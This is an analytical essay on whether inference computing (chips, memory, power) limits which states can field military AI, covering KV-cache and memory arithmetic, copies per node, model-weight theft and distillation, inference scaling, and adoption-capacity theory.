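# Inference computing as a limit on which states can field military AI

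## What does it take to run an AI model?

Inference computing is the chips, attached memory, electricity and buildings needed to run a finished AI model. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, need a great deal of it. Armed forces have begun building these models into their own software. One example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-supported command and targeting software. Each answer an officer gets from a model uses computing on a machine that somebody has to own, power and keep connected.

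An AI model is a file, which a state might steal from the company that made it or, if the model is open-weight (published for anyone to copy), download from the internet. To use the model in war, the state also needs chips to run it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a file can be copied at almost no cost, whereas a chip can do only so much work per second, and nobody else can use it while one user occupies it. Some analysts infer that strong military AI will stay with a few compute-rich states, meaning states that can draw on a large stock of AI chips through their government or their companies. Their inference depends on a gap between the best model a military possesses and its fielded capability, which is the AI work it can run where and when it needs it.

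### Weights, training and inference

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers. Developers call these numbers parameters or weights, and they call the file that holds them the model weights. Anyone with this file can run the model on suitable chips.

Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The developer feeds a huge body of text through the model in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word, and keeps adjusting the weights so that the model predicts the next token better. A training run for one of the largest models takes several months and hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026). Inference means running the trained model to get output. The weights no longer change, and the user expects a reply within seconds.

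One reply takes a tiny fraction of the computing that went into training, but replies add up. Sastry and colleagues cite two estimates, published in 2021, of inference's share of AI computing: 80 to 90% from Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, and 90% from Amazon's cloud business. Both predate ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence for today's share.

### The path of one request

Suppose an analyst pastes a 40-page report of perhaps 20,000 words, or about 27,000 tokens, into a model and asks for a summary. The server has already loaded the model's weights from disk into the memory attached to its chips, and it keeps them there. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) divides the handling of the request into three stages. First, the request waits until scheduling software gives it a place on the chips. During prefill, the chips process all 27,000 tokens of the prompt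 together and produce the first token of the summary. During decode, they produce the remaining tokens one at a time, using each new token as input for the next, until a special token marks the end.

During prefill the chips also store intermediate results for every token, because later tokens will need them. Engineers call this store the key-value cache, or KV cache. It is the working memory of the request, and it grows with the text. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give its size as

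$$2 \times L \times h \times d \times n \times 2 \text{ bytes},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers in the model, $h$ the number of key-value "heads" in each layer, $d$ the count of numbers that a head keeps for each token, and $n$ the number of tokens so far. (The first 2 is there because the chips store a key and a value; the last is the two bytes that each number occupies.) For Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, that comes to about a third of a megabyte per token. The cache takes 1.3 GB at 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB at 128,000. The analyst's report would need almost 9 GB.

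Much military work would involve agents, programs that call a model repeatedly during one task. A server running agents should save the cache between calls. It then has to process only the tokens added since the last call, as *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) describes.

Prefill and decode are limited by different parts of the hardware. In prefill, the chips do a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data they fetch, so the speed of their arithmetic sets the pace. In decode, the chips have to fetch the weights and the cache from memory for every token and do rather little arithmetic with them, so the arithmetic units spend most of the time waiting for data. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, note that memory speed has been falling further behind arithmetic speed for years: the arithmetic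 speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while the speed of their memory rose only 17-fold.

Operators avoid some of the waiting by batching requests. The server fetches the weights once and uses them to produce one token for each of, say, 64 requests. In older systems, a batch had to run until its longest request finished. With continuous batching, which *Prefill-Decode Aggregation or Disaggregation?* (2025) describes, a new request can join as soon as another leaves. For military purposes, each running session counts as a copy of the model working on its own task. One set of chips thus serves many copies at once, and its throughput is the number of tokens it processes per second across all of them.

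### Memory size decides whether a model runs

The first requirement for running a model is enough memory to hold its weights. An AI chip is a processor built for AI work. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, has 80 GB of memory. A node is a server that usually holds eight AI chips, so a node of eight H100s has 640 GB.

The space a model's weights take up depends on the number of parameters and the precision used to store each one. Developers commonly use 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, and Patel and Singh report that good methods can store each parameter in three or four bits with minimal loss of accuracy. The table shows the effect on four open-weight models.

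| Model | Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | What holds the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4.5 GB | a laptop |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | 39 GB | one H100 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 562.5 GB | one node of eight H100s |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 3,200 GB | 900 GB | two such nodes |

The 16-bit sizes of the two Llama models come from Patel and Singh, and the 4-bit sizes of the two larger models come from Ha, Rhee and colleagues in *HyPAIC* (2026). The other figures are calculated from these by multiplication. The hardware in the last column holds the weights and leaves some room for working memory, though only about 77 GB on the H100 node. The strongest closed models may be larger still. *HyPAIC* cites an outside estimate of up to 5.3 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. If that is right,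 a thief would need five H100 nodes just to hold the weights at 4 bits.

A state that bought cheaper machines would probably need several to run a large model. Ha and colleagues found in a simulation that running Kimi K2.5 at an acceptable speed took eight linked DGX Sparks, which are $4,699 Nvidia desktop computers with 128 GB of memory each. When memory was full and the simulated machines had to read weights from disk, output fell to single-digit tokens per second. The team works for SK hynix, a memory manufacturer, and is proposing a computer with far more memory. It therefore has an interest in making today's machines look inadequate, though anyone can check the capacity figures by multiplying.

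A small model can run on an edge device, a computer on or near the weapon or unit that uses it, so it doesn't need a data centre. One way to improve a small model is distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a stronger one.

### Memory speed and chip count decide how much work it does

Once a model fits, the pace of decode for a single request has a simple ceiling:

$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{bytes the memory delivers per second}}{\text{bytes the chips must read per token}}.$$

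A machine can have ample memory for a model and still run it very slowly. In an example from Ha and colleagues, a current stack of the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip holds 36 GB and delivers about 1,000 GB per second. Reading all of it takes 0.036 seconds, so a model that filled the stack and needed all its weights for every token could produce at most about 28 tokens per second for one request. If the stack had 16 times the capacity and the same speed, a model that filled it would be limited to fewer than two tokens per second. The DGX Spark's memory delivers 273 GB per second, so a model of this kind that filled its 128 GB would run at about two tokens per second.

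Most of the largest models use a design called mixture of experts to reduce the amount of data read from memory for each token. The model contains many sub-networks, and each token passes through only a few of them. Kimi K2.5 has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion for any one token, so at 4 bits it reads about 18 GB per token instead of 562.5 GB. This makes the model much faster, but all the weights still have to be in memory because the next token may need different ones.

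Batching raises throughput well above the single-request ceiling, because the chips read the weights only once per step for the whole batch. The gain is limited because every copy adds its own KV cache, which the chips must also read at every step. Beyond that limit, doing more work requires more chips, each with its own memory. How many copies a given number of chips can run depends on the model, the length of the texts and the speed that users will accept.

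Demand for inference computing has also grown because developers now get better answers by letting a model use more computing on each task, a practice known as inference scaling. They usually do this with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Ma and Patterson list these models among the trends that make inference harder, because the extra tokens fill up the cache and take time to produce.

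### Chips, nodes and megawatts

Comparing national stocks of computing requires a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent, because the chips differ. The research institute Epoch AI, which tracks AI computing, calculates H100-equivalents in its *AI Chip Sales* database by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip performs per second by the figure for one H100. Google's seventh-generation TPU performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of those TPUs count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) counts about 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips as one H100-equivalent. It estimates that the data centre Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about a million Trainium2 chips at the start of 2026, or roughly 670,000 H100-equivalents.

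H100-equivalents measure arithmetic, but decode speed is limited mostly by memory. Epoch AI has since built an Inference Performance Index that also takes in memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity to run agents, measured by this index, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its stock of raw arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. A total in H100-equivalents is still the easiest way to compare two countries, but it can mislead about how many copies of a model each could run.

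Electric power is the other common measure. Sastry and colleagues give 10.2 kilowatts for a node of eight H100s, and more than 25 megawatts for a cluster of 20,000 such chips, before networking, storage and cooling. At the top of the scale, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts New Carlisle at about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment as of November 2026. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50% at such sites.

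### One large site or many small ones

Sites of that size exist largely because of training. Van Berkel describes how a developer might train a trillion-parameter model on 8,000 racks, which are server cabinets that each draw about 120 kilowatts. Each rack holds the whole model and processes its own slice of text. After each step, the racks must average the adjustments they have computed before any of them can continue. This requires a dense, very fast network, which is much easier to build on one campus. Van Berkel was assessing proposals to put data centres in orbit, and in his admittedly crude model, the lower-capacity laser links between satellites cut training performance by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Scattered sites on the ground would have the same kind of performance loss wherever the links between them have low capacity, although Sastry and colleagues say that training across many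 data centres may become more practical.

Van Berkel estimates that a handful of racks would be enough to run eight full copies of a trillion-parameter model, each handling 64 requests at a time. The copies do not need to communicate with one another, so an operator could put them in eight different cities. He concludes that inference in orbit looks feasible, provided that each satellite handles its own stream of prompts.

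When a model is too big for one chip, the chips that share it must exchange small messages for every token, and Ma and Patterson stress that delay on the links between them matters more than capacity. So the eight chips in each node running Kimi K2.5 have to stay together, though an operator can place the nodes hundreds of kilometres apart.

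## Why might running capacity matter more than having the model?

A state that has stolen or downloaded a strong model can start with a single node and add others later. The analysts who expect military AI to stay with a few states think the scale such a state eventually reaches is what counts. Their argument, pieced together here from several authors, has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Strong models spread beyond the companies that train them. Other states steal the weights, download open-weight models, or build similar models by distillation.
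2. The military value of a model grows with the number of copies a force runs and with the computing it spends on each copy.
3. Running many copies takes a large stock of AI chips. Chips are scarce, and a few states hold most of them.
4. Therefore fielded capability stays concentrated in those states, even if many others possess the same models.

Proponents grant that models spread in order to show that strong military AI would stay with a few states even then. If companies instead manage to keep their weights secure, it stays with a few states anyway, because the others don't have the models. So the argument depends mostly on the claims about military value and about chips.

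Testing the claim that military value grows with the number of copies requires knowing how many copies a given number of chips can run, how much AI the US military used in its 2026 war with Iran, and which military tasks need many copies. Whether chips limit which states can field military AI depends on which states have them and on whether export controls and cloud rules can preserve that distribution. Smaller models that are cheaper to run could weaken this limit, because a shortage of chips hardly matters if each copy needs very few. Treating chip ownership as fielded capability also assumes that a military can keep its AI running while an enemy attacks its data centres.

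### How far models spread

Models have already leaked. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., RAND, 2024) counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and possibly two. Meta's language model appeared online in March 2023, and the head of the French company Mistral confirmed a leak in January 2024.

Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, is a slower route, and people disagree about how much it achieves. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill American models. Anthropic has a stake in the dispute because it sells the models in question and wants the US government to punish the practice. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage thinks people sometimes overstate the effect. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he points out that even if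 the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by distilling OpenAI's o1, R1 still fell short of OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks.

Brundage also thinks that companies can protect weights against skilled state attackers. A trillion-parameter model takes up a few terabytes, and almost nobody, even among a company's own researchers, needs direct access to the file. A data centre could therefore strictly limit outgoing data. If he's right, the best models may stay protected while models some months behind them circulate. The argument would still hold in that case, since anyone can already download Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

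### What a thief still has to pay

The case for discounting stolen weights starts from inference scaling. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, wrote when unnamed employees of leading AI companies were reporting only modest gains from training much bigger models. He asked what would follow if developers improved performance mainly through more inference. As a rule of thumb he suggested

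$$\text{effective orders of magnitude} = \text{orders of magnitude of pre-training} + 0.7 \times \text{orders of magnitude of inference}.$$

Suppose a developer uses 100 times more computing for inference on each task, an increase of two orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The formula gives a gain of 1.4 orders of magnitude, as if the developer had used about 25 times more computing in pre-training, the main stage of training.

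In Ord's comparison, a developer can get equally good answers by using 25 times more computing to train a model or 100 times more to run it. Extra training improves the weights, so anyone who steals them gets the full improvement. Extra inference has to be supplied for every task, so a thief with the same chips could do only 1% as many tasks. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could run "millions" of copies of it. A hundredfold increase in inference would cut that number by 99%. Ord's comparison probably overstates the difference, because a model trained with 25 times more computing would normally have more parameters and so need more chips to run as well. Even so, a thief seems likely to gain less from a model that relies on more inference.

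On this view, stealing a model saves only the cost of training it, and Ord notes that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 had been falling about fourfold a year. If the thief used the model as heavily as people use today's leading models, running it would make up "the lion's share" of the thief's costs.

Nevo and colleagues also considered inference costs but came to nearly the opposite view. They call the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI company because the weights combine everything that is hard about building a model: the computing, the data and the improvements in method. Someone who steals the weights needs only the model's architecture, which may be possible to work out from the weights, and computing for inference, which Nevo and colleagues put at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. They compare this with reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200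 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

These figures allow a rough test. At that price, $78 million buys at least 15.6 trillion tokens of inference. An intelligence service that fed 40-page reports of 27,000 tokens each into a stolen GPT-4 could process about 580 million of them before it had spent as much on running the model as OpenAI spent on training it. At 100,000 reports a day, that would take almost 16 years. If each report took 100 times as much computing, the service would get there in 58 days. So the RAND view fits ordinary use of a model that answers quickly, and Ord's view fits heavy use of a model that reasons at length. (The prices are estimates from 2024, and both training and inference costs have changed since.)

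Neither sum shows that poorer states will go without. Most defence ministries could find $78 million to train or run a model if they thought it important. Ord's point about costs supports the conclusion about concentration only if the thief can't get the chips at any reasonable price. Besides saving money, theft spares a state from assembling the thousands of linked chips, training data and skilled people needed to train a model, which many states have no prospect of doing. Those states need both weights and chips, and it makes little sense to ask which matters more until they have one of the two.

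Ord later softened his claim. In the revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, published in October 2025 as a technical report of the Centre for the Governance of AI, he says that inference scaling would "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights. He makes an exception for thieves who want excellent performance on only a handful of tasks, such as acquiring information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons. Inference scaling helps them because they can take a weaker model and use enormous amounts of computing on each task.

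A state whose chips can handle a million ordinary tasks a day could instead spend 100,000 times the usual computing on each of ten tasks, such as a cyber operation against a single important network. Ord warns that extra computing eventually stops helping, though developers keep raising that limit. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much computing as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. A state short of chips may therefore still reach a high level of performance occasionally, but not thousands of times a day.

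### When developers put the extra inference into training

Ord's argument about theft assumes that users run the extra inference when they query the model. Developers can also run it during training, which makes stolen weights more valuable.

AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind described in 2017, is the standard example. Its neural network took a board position as input and produced a set of promising moves and an estimate of who would win. DeepMind had the network play 25,000 games against itself, using a search procedure that ran the network thousands of times to look ahead. Search made the play much stronger but required much more computation. DeepMind then trained the network to predict, without search, the moves it had chosen with search. The improved network played the next 25,000 games, and this cycle repeated for 40 days.

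According to Ord, the final version of AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search, far above the low 3,000s of the best human players. Without search, the network still reached 3,055, which is professional level. Someone who stole the weights but had hardly any chips would have a professional-level player, because DeepMind had already done the searching during training. They would need more computing power for superhuman play.

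Ord thinks developers might do the same with language models, which would greatly speed up progress. He also says the process could stall early, and that no laboratory had visibly made it work as of October 2025. He expects developers to use extra inference in both ways. To the extent that they use it in training, a thief gets a better model without paying for the improvement, but the number of copies he can run still depends on his chips.

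### One flagship product or a full production line

Another version of the argument is about volume. In the commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim, an information scientist at RAND who worked with Sastry on *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, expected Chinese models to match American ones that year and thought Washington would draw the wrong lesson. He compared AI chips to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make many products or make them in volume. Similarly, a country with fewer chips can train a competitive model, because training takes only a fraction of any country's computing, but it can't deploy the model as widely.

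Heim then compares AI systems to "virtual employees". With roughly ten times China's computing capacity, he writes, the United States can field proportionally more of them. (A chart in the same commentary shows the United States with 77% of capacity and China with 12%, which is closer to six times.) Inference scaling makes computing capacity matter more, he explains in *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, a ChinaTalk interview. If a model takes ten seconds to answer instead of one, the same chips can serve far fewer users. He also calls stealing weights a shortcut that can bypass the need for training chips, and says such leaks undermine American export controls.

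Heim's examples are drug discovery, logistics, industrial robotics and AI research. These concern a whole economy, and they are weaker evidence about war because a military uses only part of its country's computing. Suppose the American armed forces used 1% of American chips. On the shares in Heim's chart, China could match them by giving its own forces about 6% of Chinese chips. It could keep matching them until American military use reached roughly 16% of the American stock, which would take all of China's chips to match. So a large national lead in chips becomes a military lead only if war takes a great deal of AI, or if the weaker state can't or won't divert chips from its companies. Heim adds that some applications need little computing and still matter for national security, and that China might already lead in computer vision.

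*Why America Wins*, an essay by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defends a scenario in which China steals finished weights and algorithmic secrets from American companies and still trails by three to six months through 2028. The group estimates that the United States had about five times China's share of advanced chips in 2024. But companies divide those chips among themselves, and even Google had only about 15% of the world's total. In the scenario, China pools most of its chips in one national project with 10% of the world's computing, while the leading American company has 15 to 20%, so the fivefold lead between the countries shrinks to at most twofold between the two projects. A military that could commandeer its country's data centres could narrow a gap in computing the same way.

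China still trails in the scenario because chips limit how fast a laboratory can test new ideas. Whoever has more chips keeps building better models, and a stolen model goes out of date. The group assumes that even a thousand times more top-level researchers would speed up progress only 25-fold, because they would be waiting for computing. This mechanism differs from Heim's because it concerns who has the best model next year. China's failure to catch up in the scenario is the group's forecast, so it can't count as evidence. The group itself says that China would be in a strong position if the decisive period came in the 2030s, when it might be making large numbers of its own chips.

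Anthropic takes a position between these two. It says computing is critical both for training the best models and for deploying them in commerce and national security. In one of its two scenarios for 2028, the United States tightens its controls on chips and distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, the United States does not tighten them, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains a military advantage by putting slightly weaker models to use faster. Anthropic ranks model quality as the most important part of the competition, ahead of how widely a country uses its models. It also writes that a government with a new capability in autonomous targeting or swarm coordination could field it "in weeks, not years". If so, running capacity would not hold a government back for long.

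Anthropic has a commercial interest in this account. The company asks Washington to restrict its Chinese competitors' access to chips and American models, and to promote exports of American AI. Its claims about China's shortage of chips need checking against sources that don't sell AI. In the ChinaTalk interview, for example, the historian Chris Miller noted that renting AI chips reportedly cost less in China than in the United States, which would be odd if Chinese firms were desperate for them. He thought weak demand might explain it.

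### Small sites are harder to watch

Inference can be spread across many sites, which weakens the idea that computing is easy to control. Ord pointed out in his first essay that governments would find it harder to track advanced models by watching the largest data centres. In the later report, he expects chip export controls, data centre monitoring and rules that make cloud companies check their customers to become less effective at stopping the spread of AI, because many more companies and sites can supply inference.

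ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, drew the opposite conclusion in his interview with Heim, saying that inference scaling strengthens the case for export controls because countries will need far more chips. Heim agreed. Both sides can be right, because they have different aims for the controls. Controls have little hope of stopping a rival from running any copies of a dangerous model, because a few nodes in an ordinary building would be enough. They have a better chance of keeping the rival from running millions of copies, since it would have to buy, smuggle or rent chips in quantities that are hard to hide. The argument about military concentration depends only on limiting the number of copies.

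### Is AI like an aircraft carrier?

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz proposes adoption-capacity theory to explain why some ways of fighting spread to many armed forces and others to very few. He argues that to adopt an innovation, a force needs the money to buy or build the technology and the organisational capacity to change how it recruits, trains and operates. Innovations that demand a lot of both spread to few states. The table gives three of his cases, as Albert Chavez summarises them in a *Strategic Studies Quarterly* review.

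| Innovation | Money needed | Organisational change needed | Who adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier warfare | high | high | very few navies; most relied on submarines and anti-ship missiles, or sided with the United States |
| Nuclear weapons | high, but falling over time | low | a few major powers, then others as the cost fell |
| Suicide bombing | low | high | al-Qaeda, but not older groups such as the Provisional IRA and ETA |

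Money is easier to measure than organisational capacity. Horowitz used a terrorist group's age to estimate how flexible it was, but critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for security scholars, argued that the group's size would have been a better measure.

Horowitz applied the theory to AI himself in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He observed that a remotely piloted Reaper drone and one flown by an algorithm would look the same from outside, because the difference is software. Software spreads easily. He thought the main barrier was the hardware needed for training, and wrote that running a finished algorithm takes far less computing power. He also expected commercial demand to speed up AI's spread, as it did with railways in the 19th century, whereas stealth technology, which has only military uses, spread slowly. In a later essay,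 *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, he added that spies could steal knowledge about algorithms even where hardware remained a barrier. He made an exception for artificial general intelligence, a system that can work across many domains, which he thought could give the first country to build it a substantial advantage.

Horowitz was writing about systems that each do one job, such as recognising objects in drone footage. His assumption that running costs are low still looks sound for those systems, since a small model can run on an edge device. It no longer holds for large language models that use thousands of tokens on each problem. In the terms of his theory, inference scaling turns AI from a technology with a high one-off cost, which a state can avoid by stealing the model, into one with a high cost for every unit of use.

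Even so, a carrier is a poor comparison, because a navy that wants one has to pay for a whole ship, its aircraft and its escorts. A state can buy computing in small amounts, as much as it can afford. On financial grounds, then, the theory gives no reason to expect only a few states to have military AI. One would expect many states to have some and a few to have a great deal, so the important question is whether having a great deal wins wars.

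Organisational change may be the harder part. Horowitz thought that an armed force could adopt software for sorting drone footage fairly easily, because it doesn't threaten anyone's status. Replacing a few expensive crewed aircraft with swarms of cheap drones would be much more disruptive, and he saw a warning in the US military's failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on carriers by itself. An early leader can also lose its advantage. Britain's Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but used it mainly to spot targets for battleships, and the American and Japanese navies overtook it. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed, because coordinating the ship, its aircraft and the rest of the fleet was too difficult.

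If only a few states end up fielding a lot of AI, scarce chips may therefore not be the reason. Finding a state with plenty of chips and little military AI, or one with few chips whose forces use AI heavily, would separate the two explanations.

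## How many copies can a given number of chips run?

With 1,000 AI chips, a state can run roughly 500 to 50,000 copies of a strong open-weight model at once. The range is so wide partly because a copy may be a chat session that reads a page and writes a paragraph, or an agent that rereads a hundred pages before every step. The newest chips also do many times the work of older ones. Any estimate depends on how much memory a server needs to run the model at all and how many tokens it can then process.

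### The smallest server that can hold the model

A server has to hold the model's weights plus a cache for every session it is running:

$$\text{memory} = \text{parameters} \times \text{bytes per parameter} + \text{sessions} \times \text{tokens per session} \times \text{cache per token}.$$

*Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), a paper on planning AI servers, uses the example of a model built like DeepSeek-V3.2, with 671 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take 671 GB. Each token adds 70 KB of cache, about a fifth of what Llama 3 70B needs, because DeepSeek's models compress the cache. The analyst's 40-page report of 27,000 tokens takes 1.9 GB of cache, compared with almost 9 GB for Llama.

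The paper assumes two nodes of eight H20s each, a chip that Nvidia made for China under American export rules. One node has 768 GB of memory, so it could hold the weights with 97 GB to spare, enough to keep about 50 of those reports open at a time. A second node raises the spare memory to 865 GB and the number of open reports to about 450. Both counts are upper limits, because the software also needs some memory.

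Nvidia gives a similar calculation for DeepSeek R1, which has the same number of parameters, stored at four bits on eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. Weights and temporary results take about 80 GB on each chip, leaving 100 GB for cache. A short exchange, with 1,000 tokens in and 2,000 out, needs about 200 MB, so each chip has room for 500 exchanges and the eight-chip node has room for 4,000. The node has room for about 420 reports of 27,000 tokens, or fewer than 90 texts of 131,000 tokens.

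Some models are already too big for one of these nodes. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX* that Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, doesn't fit on a single B200 server. At four bits per parameter, its weights alone take 1,400 GB, nearly all of the roughly 1,440 GB that eight B200s have by Nvidia's figures. The three work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that runs public tests of AI chips. They put K3 in the same size range as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5, although Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models.

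### From tokens to copies

Once the model fits, the number of copies depends on how fast the chips process tokens and how fast each copy uses them:

$$\text{copies} = \frac{\text{nodes} \times \text{tokens per second per node} \times \text{utilisation}}{\text{tokens per second that one copy uses}}.$$

Utilisation is the share of the chips' capacity that does useful work, averaged over the day. It is always below 100%, because demand rises and falls.

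DeepSeek published an unusually full account of its service in early 2025. According to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, which repeats the company's figures, the service processed 608 billion input tokens a day, 56.3% of them from cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. Users received 20 to 22 tokens per second. The service ran on nodes of eight H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. A node could process 73,700 input tokens per second, including cached ones, or generate 14,800 output tokens per second. Atlas Cloud reports that an average of 226.75 nodes were in use, with a peak of 278.

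Dividing the day's input by the reading rate gives 95 nodes, and dividing the output by the writing rate gives 131. The total is almost exactly DeepSeek's average of 227, so the rates describe a day of live traffic rather than a laboratory peak. Averaged over the reading and writing nodes, output is about 8,575 tokens per second per node.

For utilisation, the average number of nodes divided by the peak gives 82%. If a copy writes 21 tokens per second, one node runs

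$$\frac{1 \times 8{,}575 \times 0.82}{21} \approx 335 \text{ copies}.$$

A stock of 1,000 chips is 125 nodes and runs about 42,000 copies. A stock of 100,000 chips runs about 4.2 million. At the busiest hour, with every chip working, each figure is about a fifth higher. A military would probably have much more uneven demand than a chat service, and so lower utilisation on quiet days.

A single node of eight H800s cannot hold the full model, because it has 640 GB of memory and the weights take up 671 GB. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how DeepSeek spread the model over groups of nodes, with four nodes working together on prefill and 18 on decode. The smallest complete set on that plan is 22 nodes, or 176 chips. A force with only one node would have to compress the model or buy chips with more memory, and it would also lose some of the efficiency of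 a large group.

For some work, such as summarising documents, the number finished per day is a more useful measure than the number of copies running. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* gives DeepSeek's rates per H800 chip as 4,026 uncached tokens read and 1,850 written per second. At those rates, reading a 27,000-token report and writing a 500-word summary takes one chip about seven seconds. An intelligence service with 100,000 such reports a day would need about ten H800s at 82% utilisation, if the rates hold for texts of that length. The number of chips therefore hardly limits such summaries, as long as the service accepts a model that answers quickly.

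### Different chips, different software

Export-grade chips generate text faster than their peak arithmetic speed suggests. *Together with SGLang* (2025), by the research group LMSYS, reports that DeepSeek-R1 running on H20s processed 16,500 input tokens and generated 5,700 output tokens per second on each node, with prompts of 4,096 tokens. An H20 has only 15% of the peak arithmetic speed of an H800, yet its output rate was 39% of the rate DeepSeek reported for H800s. The comparison is rough because LMSYS ran a test, while DeepSeek measured customer traffic. *Think Before You Grid-Search* explains that memory speed limits how fast an H20 generates output, so its reduced arithmetic speed has little effect at that stage. In prefill, when the chip processes the prompt, the reduction takes full effect. A count in H100-equivalents would therefore make the H20 look much weaker at generating output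 than it is.

Newer chips improve on older ones by more than their specifications suggest, partly because Nvidia links more of them together. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (June 2025) reported 7,583 output tokens per second per chip for the same 671-billion-parameter model on a rack of 72 linked chips. That is 2.7 times the figure for an H100 and about four times DeepSeek's own rate per H800, though the test used 2,000-token prompts, which are easier to serve than live traffic.

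The number of copies a chip can run also depends on software. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, tracked how fast various chips ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro model after its release in April 2026. On the B200, throughput per megawatt rose from about 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second in six weeks, on unchanged hardware. AMD's MI355X generated only one or two tokens per second for each user on the first day, but AMD's engineers raised its throughput more than a hundredfold within a month. A state that has the chips but lacks such engineers, or can't use the software that others publish, would run far fewer copies than these figures imply.

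### Agents that re-read long texts

Agents are harder to serve than chat users because each call an agent makes includes everything it has read so far. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a test that directly measures how many agents a server can run. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models and chips, recorded agents fixing problems in public software projects. Its test replays those recordings on a server and adds agents until replies become too slow. Requests average about 27,000 input tokens and run up to 131,000. According to the firm's *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, the test also pauses between calls, for a median of about a second, to represent the time an agent spends running programs.

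Nvidia reports that, at the slowest permitted speed, each GB300 chip in a linked rack of 72 supports 57.5 agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro, while each older H200 supports 1.4. The true gap is probably smaller, because Nvidia's own engineers tuned the software for the GB300. Artificial Analysis set up the H200 itself and says that the H200 may have more room for improvement. It also gives the slowest permitted speed as 20 tokens per second, while Nvidia gives it as 30.

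*AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (Vaughan, 2026) lists how many agents each system supports per megawatt: 61,354 for the GB300 racks, 21,053 for single servers of B300s, 3,551 for AMD's MI355X and 2,594 for the H200. These counts include only the power that the chips and their memory draw. Shan and colleagues estimate that each B200 needs about 2.17 kilowatts from the grid, including cooling and other overheads. If a GB300 needs about as much, a megawatt from the grid supports about 26,500 agents, less than half the published figure. At the same rate, 100,000 chips need about 217 megawatts.

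Agents in everyday use read more than those in the Artificial Analysis test. SemiAnalysis built a test called AgentX from recordings of its own staff's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When Quilici and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 models on it, the median input was 88,000 tokens per request and the median output was 413. An agent of this kind reads more than 200 tokens for every token it writes.

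Caching reduces the chip time an agent needs. In an example session in SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology*, one late request takes 234,900 tokens from cache, processes 1,600 new ones and writes 390. Over the whole session, 92.6% of the input comes from cache. At DeepSeek's H800 rates, reading 88,000 tokens afresh would occupy a chip for about 22 seconds, while reading only the 7.4% that isn't in the cache would take 1.6 seconds. Including the time spent writing output, an agent without a cache uses about 12 times as much chip time as one with a cache.

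But the cache fills up the chips' memory. Quilici and colleagues ran 384 sessions at once on what appears to be a single server of eight B300s, whose memory could hold about 43 million tokens of cache, or 112,000 per session. The chips' memory already held 91% of the input. B200s have less memory and could hold only 22 million tokens. With 196 sessions, their memory held 73% of the input, and nearly 20% came from the server's slower main memory.

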